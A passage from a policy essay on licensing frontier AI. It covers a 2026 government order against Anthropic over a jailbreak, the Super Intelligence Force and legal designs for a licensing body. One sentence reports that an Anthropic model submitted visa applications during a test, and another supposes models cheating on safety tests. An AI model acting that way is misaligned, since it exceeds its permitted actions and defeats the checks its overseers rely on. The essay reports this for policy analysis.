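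Kessler told the House that the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing office. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still be too weak for an exceptionally dangerous model, so this does not prove the order was a mistake. But it would help to know when CAISI reached this view and whether Lutnick had heard it before he signed.

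These arguments support a fast, temporary order better than they support what the department did. Lutnick could have given the order an expiry date and sent Anthropic the evidence in writing, and neither step would have helped a hacker. He could also have published the test that a jailbreak had to meet before the government would intervene. Anthropic showed that this was possible when it proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points:

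1. how much they add to what existing tools can do
2. how many kinds of attack they help with
3. how easily someone could turn them into a real attack
4. how easy they are to discover

None of this reveals an exploit. It would also have suited Anthropic, since the Amazon technique would score low on the first point if Anthropic's own tests were right. The government had not written the standard, and Anthropic is drafting the full version with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

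### A licence in all but name

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single step did. The administration decided what standards a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could get it. The think tank also accuses the administration of punishing companies that did not comply with its requests, though officials cited security as the reason for the order against Anthropic. The term "de facto licensing" fairly describes how the system worked in June and July. It is harder to apply to models that nobody held back, since the government may have had no view about them.

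The think tank's larger worry is political abuse. With no public rules, it points out, a president could secretly name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the Democratic one, or hold back a model while approving one from a company in which his family had invested. It gives no evidence that either has happened. It concedes that another administration might legitimately have taken similar action against Mythos, but objects that nobody could tell a legitimate decision from a corrupt one.

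The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes formal licensing of AI and expects it to bring capture, politicisation and legal uncertainty, but it considers the White House's informal version worse in some ways. The Food and Drug Administration has to decide on technical grounds, give its reasons and hear appeals, and Congress limits its powers. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate in private over a penalty it could not have foreseen, because nobody had used export controls this way before.

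Cato compares a formal regime as it is meant to work with an informal one as it actually worked, which makes the formal one look better. The informal process also gave Anthropic its models back in less than three weeks, while the FDA's usual target for reviewing a new drug is about ten months. But Anthropic could not have relied on that speed. If the talks had gone badly, Lutnick would have had no deadline for deciding, and the company could not have asked for a hearing. The bills before Congress that would formalise approval could provide both a deadline and a hearing.

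### Favouritism and the rival's report

In the summer of 2026, the pressure came mainly from the government, whereas most accounts of regulatory capture describe pressure from industry. According to Claims Journal, both Anthropic and OpenAI considered the interventions excessive for the safety problems officials had identified, and OpenAI made significant changes to a model called Sol at the government's request. The government also took Anthropic's best products off the market days after their launch, which a regulator controlled by the labs would probably not have done.

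Comparing the two companies is the closest thing to a test for favouritism. The Defense Department had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, while OpenAI had signed a contract with the department. The government then sent Anthropic an order that threatened penalties, but sent OpenAI only a request. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out.

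However, officials could have had innocent reasons for treating the two companies differently. Fable was already in public hands, while OpenAI had not yet launched its model. Amodei had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Officials with no grudge against either company might have ordered the one that refused and asked the one that agreed. Lutnick made this explanation less convincing when he wrote afterwards that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He may have meant only security, but the word could cover almost anything an official wanted from a model.

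Fewer than four weeks of action against two companies is too little evidence to show which explanation is right, or how often a permanent body would misuse the same power. The officials belonged to one administration, with an unusually personal style of dealing with companies, and they were improvising the procedure. Much of the public detail comes from Anthropic. No one outside the government knows whether the order prevented a cyberattack, which would be the best argument for it. The episode does show that officials can stop a frontier model in an afternoon without a licensing law.

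Industry still had influence in the meantime. Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak, and The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny this, but said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call". Amazon's motives are unclear, because it develops its own AI models but is also a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude. Whatever happened in this case, an official who can remove a product overnight will attract both honest and dishonest reports from that product's competitors.

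The rules that made factory auditors more honest in Gujarat would not have changed the Commerce Department's decision on June 12, because the labs neither paid the department nor chose it. The decision depended on a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss at will. Making an AI licensing body financially independent of the labs would not make it independent of the White House.

### The Super Intelligence Force

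The administration's next moves were more public, but they left political officials in charge. On September 29, Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord with voluntary pledges on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

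On October 4 President Trump announced a task force named the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent are members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton used to run the SEC, which supervises FINRA, and he may let the AI industry set up a self-regulatory organisation of its own, according to Daws (2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

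The other leaders are Scott Kupor, Emil Michael and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Kupor is a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders are among the largest donors to the campaign against strict AI rules. Michael, an undersecretary at the Defense Department, is building the system through which labs will warn the government about hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Anthropic would therefore be reporting its problems to the department that declared it a supply-chain risk. Political control and industry influence can evidently coexist in one small group.

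The task force began by telling AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their models and correct it immediately. An Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman cited by Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force's leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting, on October 15, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. No published rule defined rogue behaviour or set out what would happen if a company reported it late. At the same meeting, the leaders adopted a charter giving them 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI, and commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers.

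The task force and the six companies first agreed on dates for the accord on December 3. The White House published them that evening on X, through its Rapid Response 47 account, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

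This is an improvement on June, because all six companies have the same commitments and anyone can read them. Oddly, though, a company has to hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards are due, and it will write those standards itself. The auditor has no deadline for finishing. The "critical areas" that the internal controls should monitor are also not fully defined, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese account of Semafor's reporting. Each company will apparently choose its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old rules.

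The accord carries no penalty for missing a date, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The six companies may meet the dates anyway, because they saw what happened to Anthropic in June after it declined a voluntary request.

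## Legal limits and proposed safeguards for an AI licensing body

The six companies could sign the September accord without any new law, but a body with the power to refuse a release would need a statute. That statute would have to survive lawsuits from labs with billions of dollars at stake. The Constitution limits who may hold this power and how they may use it.

### Giving government power to a private body

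Hassabis would give the power to a private organisation. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can let a private body help regulate an industry only if a government agency keeps the final authority. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier has written a paper on whether a FINRA for AI could meet this test. He finds the argument for delegating to private experts serious but incomplete, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

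In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Frazier (2026) describes a dilemma for the agency supervising a private body. Loose supervision lets the body exercise public power without answering to the public, while close supervision brings back the approvals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

A lawsuit by Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, has tested how closely the SEC must supervise FINRA. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' funds, and ordered it to stop and to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution. Alpine sued that October. The next year FINRA concluded that Alpine had violated the order more than 35,000 times, and tried to expel the firm through a fast-track procedure.

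In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA could not expel Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the expulsion. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) stresses that the ruling was narrow, and Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court left room for later challenges when it declined to take the case. FINRA changed its rules to comply. On April 23, 2026, Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of the lawsuit. She held that FINRA is a private entity subordinate to the SEC at every stage, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

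Howell had no jurisdiction over Alpine's claim that firms facing FINRA penalties are entitled to a jury, so Alpine would have to take it straight to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). That June another appeals court ruled against a firm owner who denied that FINRA had power over him, but raised its own doubts about trials without juries, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). Those doubts probably matter more for fines than for refusing licences, because the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling requires the SEC to go before a jury when it seeks to fine someone for fraud.

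Courts disagree more sharply about the private authority that Congress created in 2020 to write and enforce national rules for horse racing under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). *Off to the Races* (2026), by the law firm FBT Gibbons, explains that three appeals courts now accept the authority's power to make rules, because the FTC can change any rule it makes. Those courts are split over its power to investigate, search and fine.

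The Sixth Circuit upheld that power because the authority "lacks the final say", according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) reissued its contrary decision, reasoning that the FTC can review a penalty afterwards but does not control the investigation that leads to it. Three states asked the Supreme Court in May to settle the matter, according to the docket for *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al* (2026).

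The Fifth Circuit thought FINRA was better supervised because the SEC can enforce the rules itself, cancel FINRA's registration and remove its directors. An AI law that gave the supervising agency the same three powers would be much easier to defend in court, but it would also give the White House more control over the body. Thomas (2026) writes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. He therefore proposes that only the private board be able to remove its members. That would protect them from the president, but the supervising agency would lack one of the powers that persuaded the Fifth Circuit.

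The board might not count as private. The Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint federal officers, and the Senate must confirm the senior ones. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objects that FINRA enforces federal law without properly appointed officers. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, argues that Congress cannot avoid the appointment requirement by giving government power to a private entity.

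Howell rejected this argument for FINRA, which grew out of an association of brokers. The argument would be stronger against a body that Congress created to license AI. In a 2010 Supreme Court case about the board that inspects company auditors, both sides agreed that the board was part of the government for constitutional purposes, although the statute called it a private corporation.

A voluntary body would avoid most of these problems. The Washington Examiner notes that Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organisation until 1983, and expects the serious constitutional questions to arise when membership of an AI body becomes compulsory.

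### When a licence restricts speech

A public agency would avoid the delegation problem, but any licensing law for AI might restrict speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss with each other. They do not expect courts to protect a model's weights, which instruct a machine and express nothing to a reader. They think courts will probably protect text that people produce with a model. The Supreme Court has not ruled on these questions, so Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume strong protection.

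A licensing law could still survive under that assumption. Courts allow some licensing of speech if the law contains safeguards, which the Supreme Court developed in cases such as *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a state board that approved films. Mark and Scher list four:

1. clear standards for approval and refusal
2. a prompt decision
3. review by a court
4. a duty on the government to justify a refusal

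The fourth could change how an AI licence works. If tests were inconclusive, even a regulator with the MONITOR Act's power to withhold approval might have to allow a model's release, because it could not justify a refusal. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by defining the danger as failure to pass a specific test, so the regulator would not have to prove that a catastrophe was likely.

How strictly courts apply these rules depends on whether they think the law targets what a model says. A rule requiring secure storage of weights does not, but a test for instructions on making a biological weapon probably does. The government would then have to show that the restriction was narrowly drawn and served a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think it could show this for biological weapons, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping terrorist groups without requiring proof of an imminent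 attack. They are less confident about the risk of a model escaping human control, which some judges may find too speculative. Scher acknowledges this difficulty even though he works at an institute that wants to halt dangerous AI development.

The Constitution also guarantees due process, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. A lab that already had a licence could probably demand a hearing before losing it. Courts make exceptions for imminent danger, and in 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize spoiled food first and hear the owner afterwards. An AI regulator could suspend a dangerous model on the same basis if a hearing followed.

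### Rules that take longer than the models

No existing agency could begin licensing AI models on its own authority. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing is such a question. They also think it would be risky to block model releases under the Defense Production Act, which presidents use to secure supplies for national defence. Thomas would use the act more modestly, to let labs form a voluntary testing body without breaking antitrust law.

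Even with a statute, ordinary procedure is slow. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a major rule before the agency proposes it. The public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House can take another 90 days to review the final version. Together, these stages can take up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. A new standard form for collecting information from the industry needs a separate approval. The steps that Mark and Scher list for it take up to 208 days, followed by a 60-day White House review.

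They want Congress to exempt AI licensing from most of this. The exemption would save months, but the comment period is when outsiders find out that an agency is about to adopt a test written by the industry. Congress could let an urgent rule take effect immediately but have it expire after six months unless the agency had taken comments by then.

### The case for a public approver

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the best-known example of licensing by a public agency. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter traces much of the agency's influence to its reputation among doctors, scientists and politicians. Companies run expensive trials because they cannot sell a drug without them. Patients and doctors can then use a new drug without investigating it themselves.

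Companies can benefit too, as an invented example shows. Suppose customers would pay $100 for a safe product and nothing for a dangerous one, and half the products are dangerous. If customers cannot tell which is which, they will pay at most $50. A company whose safe product costs $60 to make will leave the market. If customers trust an approver to keep out the dangerous products, they will pay up to $100, and the company can stay.

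Competing certifiers would find it harder to earn that trust, because customers would have to know which ones were strict. A single public agency also has a long-term reputation to protect, while a private certifier may care more about winning this year's contract. But the FDA took decades to build its reputation, and a new AI agency would start without one.

Carpenter and Carson Ezell considered whether the model would suit AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a minimum amount of experimentation combined with a licence that depends on the results, and they identify four places where AI fits it badly:

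- The product is hard to define. A drug is a fixed molecule, but a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after approval.
- Nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms. Drug regulators usually know what they are looking for and can estimate how often it happens.
- The risks can spread. A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, whereas a stolen or copied model could harm people who never used it.
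- Many companies share the work. One may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it, and it is unclear which of them should apply for the licence.

They recommend learning from lighter forms of regulation and improving the tests first, but they do not conclude that approval is impossible. Their advice is sensible if there is time, but a government that waits for mature tests may have to improvise again, as the Commerce Department did in June.

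Carpenter's earlier paper, *Protection without Capture* (2004), uses a mathematical model to show that an honest regulator can still favour established companies and early entrants. The regulator knows established companies better, so it needs less time to become confident in their products. Early entrants benefit because the first treatment for a disease meets a more urgent demand than the fifth. If an AI regulator approved OpenAI's models in 20 days and a newcomer's in 40, the gap would not prove that OpenAI had influenced the regulator, but it would harm the newcomer as much as if OpenAI had.

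### Three ways to use private bodies

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, proposed competing certifiers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government body would license private certifiers that were technically credible and independent of the industry. A lab could choose a certifier, meet its published standards and accept regular audits. In return, people harmed when a customer misused the lab's models could not sue the lab unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The government would audit the certifiers and could revoke the licence of any that ignored violations.

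Participation depends on what the legal protection is worth. A lab that expects misuse lawsuits to cost it $100 million a year will spend $30 million on certification, but one that expects to lose only $10 million will stay out. The protection can also leave victims without compensation. If a criminal used a certified model to rob a bank's customers, the customers could sue the criminal, who might have no money, but not the lab.

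Ball's plan is easier to defend in court than a compulsory licence, because a lab could release a model without a certificate. But as with all substitute permits, labs will prefer a lenient certifier. The main safeguard against this is the government's power to close a certifier down. That threat would be weaker if four of the five leading labs used the same certifier, because closing it would remove all four labs' protection at once.

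The self-regulatory organisation Thomas proposes would instead be compulsory for every frontier lab. It would write the rules and test the models, while a federal supervisor would approve the rules and decide which companies they covered. The supervisor could also demand a rule on a particular danger by a set date, and write its own if the organisation failed to produce a good one. He expects that without that threat the industry would satisfy the statute once and then stop.

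Independent members would hold two or three more seats on the board than the industry. But each new independent member would need majority support from both the industry members and the existing independents. Thomas wants people whom the labs respect, but the rule would also let the labs reject anyone they expected to be strict, which would weaken the safeguard he relies on most. It would be safer to nominate members publicly and allow a veto only for a proven conflict of interest.

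The United States regulates company accounts under a third design. One private board writes the accounting standards, each company hires an outside auditor, and another board inspects the auditors. Since 2002, compulsory fees have paid for both boards, so a company cannot punish them by withholding money. An AI version would separate defining safety from testing for it. It would also share the design's main flaw, which is that each company chooses its own auditor.

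Frazier would divide the work among private bodies by type of risk. The body for hacking risks would answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and the one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would set minimum standards for all of them, and only the government could block a release. Each private body would hold less power and so attract fewer constitutional objections. But a general-purpose model would need to satisfy every body, which would bring back the problem of complementary permits.

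### Who writes the test, who runs it and who pays

If one organisation defines safety, runs the tests and makes the decision, a company that captures it controls all three. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore assign the specifications, the shared testing equipment and the evaluations to separate organisations from the start. A lab that influenced the testers would still have to meet a definition of safety written by another organisation. This separation would slow corrections, because a tester who noticed that models were cheating on a test would have to ask another organisation to rewrite it. Each organisation would also need access to some of the same secrets, and Nguyen and colleagues expect a body with access to every lab's unreleased models to become a prime target for spies.

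The final decision should also be separate from the testing. Testers who have spent three weeks looking for dangers may want to find one to justify the effort, or may want to avoid finding one if they hope to test the lab's next model. Officials who only read the results have neither motive, but they may misunderstand technical evidence.

Compulsory funding would prevent funders from withdrawing money after a bad result. Thomas would charge companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. If those customers spent $400 billion a year on computing, a charge of 0.05 percent would raise $200 million. The statute would set upper and lower limits. But the largest payers would include Google and Amazon, which are not neutral because they also develop models. The formula also needs care. In April 2026 Churchill Downs, a racetrack company that had been billed about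 $2 million, persuaded a court that the racing authority's method of dividing its costs was arbitrary.

Random assignment stops a lab from choosing a lenient tester, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment there. It works best with many testers. If only six teams can test for biological risks and two are excluded because they have worked for the applicant, only four remain in the draw. A lab that releases several models a year will soon know all four. A team that has never seen the lab's systems will also need more time to set up its tests, and may miss something that a team familiar with those systems would have found.

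### Deadlines, reasons and secret evidence

A deadline stops a regulator from blocking a model by never deciding on it, but it can also produce bad approvals. Carpenter and his colleagues found that the FDA's deadlines caused approvals to bunch just before the deadline, and that drugs approved then later had more safety problems. FDA staff disputed the data in the team's first study, from 2008, but a fuller analysis in 2012 found a similar pattern.

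The law also has to specify what happens when the regulator misses the deadline. The application should go to a named senior official, who would have a few days to decide and would have to explain the delay in public. This would be better than automatic approval, which would reward a lab for submitting confusing documents, or automatic refusal, which would reward the regulator for doing nothing. The deadline should be paused while the regulator waits for information from the lab.

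Written reasons let a court see whether a regulator considered the evidence, but only if they are specific. In August 2026, *D.C. Panel Says SEC Must Better Explain Denial Of FINRA Rulemaking Petition* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that an appeals court had faulted the SEC for a "boilerplate" answer to a broker who objected to FINRA's arbitration rules. Several AI plans would copy the SEC or use it as the supervisor, so supervisors also need a duty to explain themselves. Detailed explanations take staff time and carry some risk of helping an attacker. A public summary and a secret annex would reduce that risk.

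Someone outside the licensing body has to read the annex. The United States has had a court for secret surveillance applications since 1978, and a 2015 law lets that court appoint outside lawyers with security clearances to argue against the government. A tribunal for AI could work similarly. *Between Contract and Command*, a law review article, argues that when FINRA imposes a penalty as severe as expulsion, the SEC or a federal court should consider the case afresh. Refusing to license a flagship model could do as much damage as expulsion, but judges would need their own technical advisers to consider such a case afresh.

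The tribunal would also need a public advocate with access to the secret files, who could appeal a reckless approval, since the lab would have no reason to. Because the government decides who gets a clearance, it could keep out the most troublesome lawyers. The tribunal should therefore be able to choose the advocate from a list of people cleared in advance.

### Equal access, staff and expiry

To prevent favouritism, an AI body could have a duty like ASCAP's to accept every complete application and treat similar ones alike, with a published scale of charges and a single queue. Equal terms can still produce unequal results, as in Carpenter's model, because the body will know some labs better. It could offer newcomers an early meeting about what to submit, though this would take some extra work. Foreign labs are harder to treat equally because, as Thomas notes, foreign nationals cannot get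 the security clearances needed for the most sensitive tests.

A cooling-off period bars officials, for a year or two after they leave, from working for the companies they judged. It addresses the hope of a future job, the reward that Laffont and Tirole considered most common. But it would make hiring harder, and Thomas estimates that an expert AI engineer already costs about $1 million a year. The body could pay former officials during the ban. If ten of its hundred evaluators left each year and each received $500,000 a year for two years, the policy would cost $10 million a year, or 5 percent of a $200 million budget. The ban would also have to cover employees on loan from the labs, whom Thomas would place on the committees that draft the rules.

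An expiry date would require a licensing body that nobody can bypass to justify its existence every few years. It would also give the labs leverage over the body, since they could lobby Congress to let it lapse or to renew it on weaker terms. Congress can also miss the date by accident. In 2025, a law protecting companies that shared information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks. An AI statute could keep the emergency powers in force during a lapse and require an outside report on the body's record a year before the renewal vote.

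Licences for individual models could expire too. Mark and Scher favour this because a permanent licence would give a lab a permanent legal claim, while an expiring one would give it little claim to renewal. Expiry would make it easier for a regulator to withdraw a model that had become dangerous, but also to punish a lab without a hearing, so the law should require written reasons for refusing a renewal.

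### One refusal, from submission to appeal

Suppose Congress adopted all of these safeguards, with 30 days for a decision and 30 for an appeal to the tribunal. A lab submits a model that it expects to earn $50 million a week. The rules forbid general release if, after testers have tried to get past the model's safeguards, it succeeds in more than 2 percent of attempts at a set of tasks involved in making a biological weapon.

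| Day | What happens | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The lab hands over a fixed copy of the model and its own test logs | The lab's name and the date |
| 1 | A random draw picks two of the four eligible testing teams | The teams' names |
| 2–22 | Each team makes 200 attempts | Nothing |
| 28 | A separate panel refuses general release but allows approved partners to use the model | The refusal, the type of danger and a summary of the reasons |
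| 31 | The lab appeals, and its cleared lawyers read the secret annex | The appeal |
| 45 | The tribunal hears the lab, the panel and the public advocate | The date of the hearing |
| 58 | The tribunal sends the decision back for better reasons | A shortened ruling |
| 68 | The panel refuses again, with a fuller explanation | A new summary |

The two teams succeed 11 and 7 times, which is 4.5 percent of their combined attempts. If the true rate were 2 percent, a total that high would occur in about one in 700 such tests. The lab does not dispute the arithmetic but objects that the testers needed two weeks of expert work to get past the safeguards, and that ordinary criminals could not do the same. The panel replies that one expert could publish the method and everyone else could copy it.

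The panel wants a third team to test how easily an amateur could use the method, but it has only two days left. It can miss the deadline, approve a model it considers dangerous, or refuse on incomplete evidence. It refuses, and the tribunal later sends the decision back because the evidence was incomplete. The deadline got the lab its first decision a few days sooner but ended up delaying it by several weeks.

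Secrecy causes a different problem during the appeal. The lab's best expert on the safeguards is a foreign national who cannot get a clearance, so the person most able to find a mistake in the annex never sees it. The lab also suspects that the panel was more lenient with a competitor whose model it approved a month earlier. The lab cannot compare the two files itself because the competitor's contains trade secrets. The tribunal's own advisers compare them and report that the panel applied the same test to both, but neither the lab nor the public can verify this.

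The public advocate argues that even the limited release is too risky, because the panel has approved 60 partner companies and any of them could leak access. The panel has to publish how it chose the partners, or it could use the list to reward friends. But publishing a full list would show hackers which companies to attack.

If the partners bring in $10 million a week, the lab loses $40 million a week compared with a general release. The 40 days between the first refusal and the second cost it about $230 million. The lab therefore has a strong reason to want fewer steps, though those steps also exposed a badly explained decision. The lab's quickest way to end these losses is to train a better safeguard and apply again, as Anthropic did informally in June. A rule limiting the second review to the changed parts could bring an answer within ten days, but the testers might miss a weakness that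 the change created elsewhere.

The lab could also argue in federal court that the licensing body itself is unconstitutional. Alpine waited three and a half years for a trial judge to dismiss its case. An AI lab that won a similar case could cast doubt on every other refusal the body had issued, including refusals of dangerous models.
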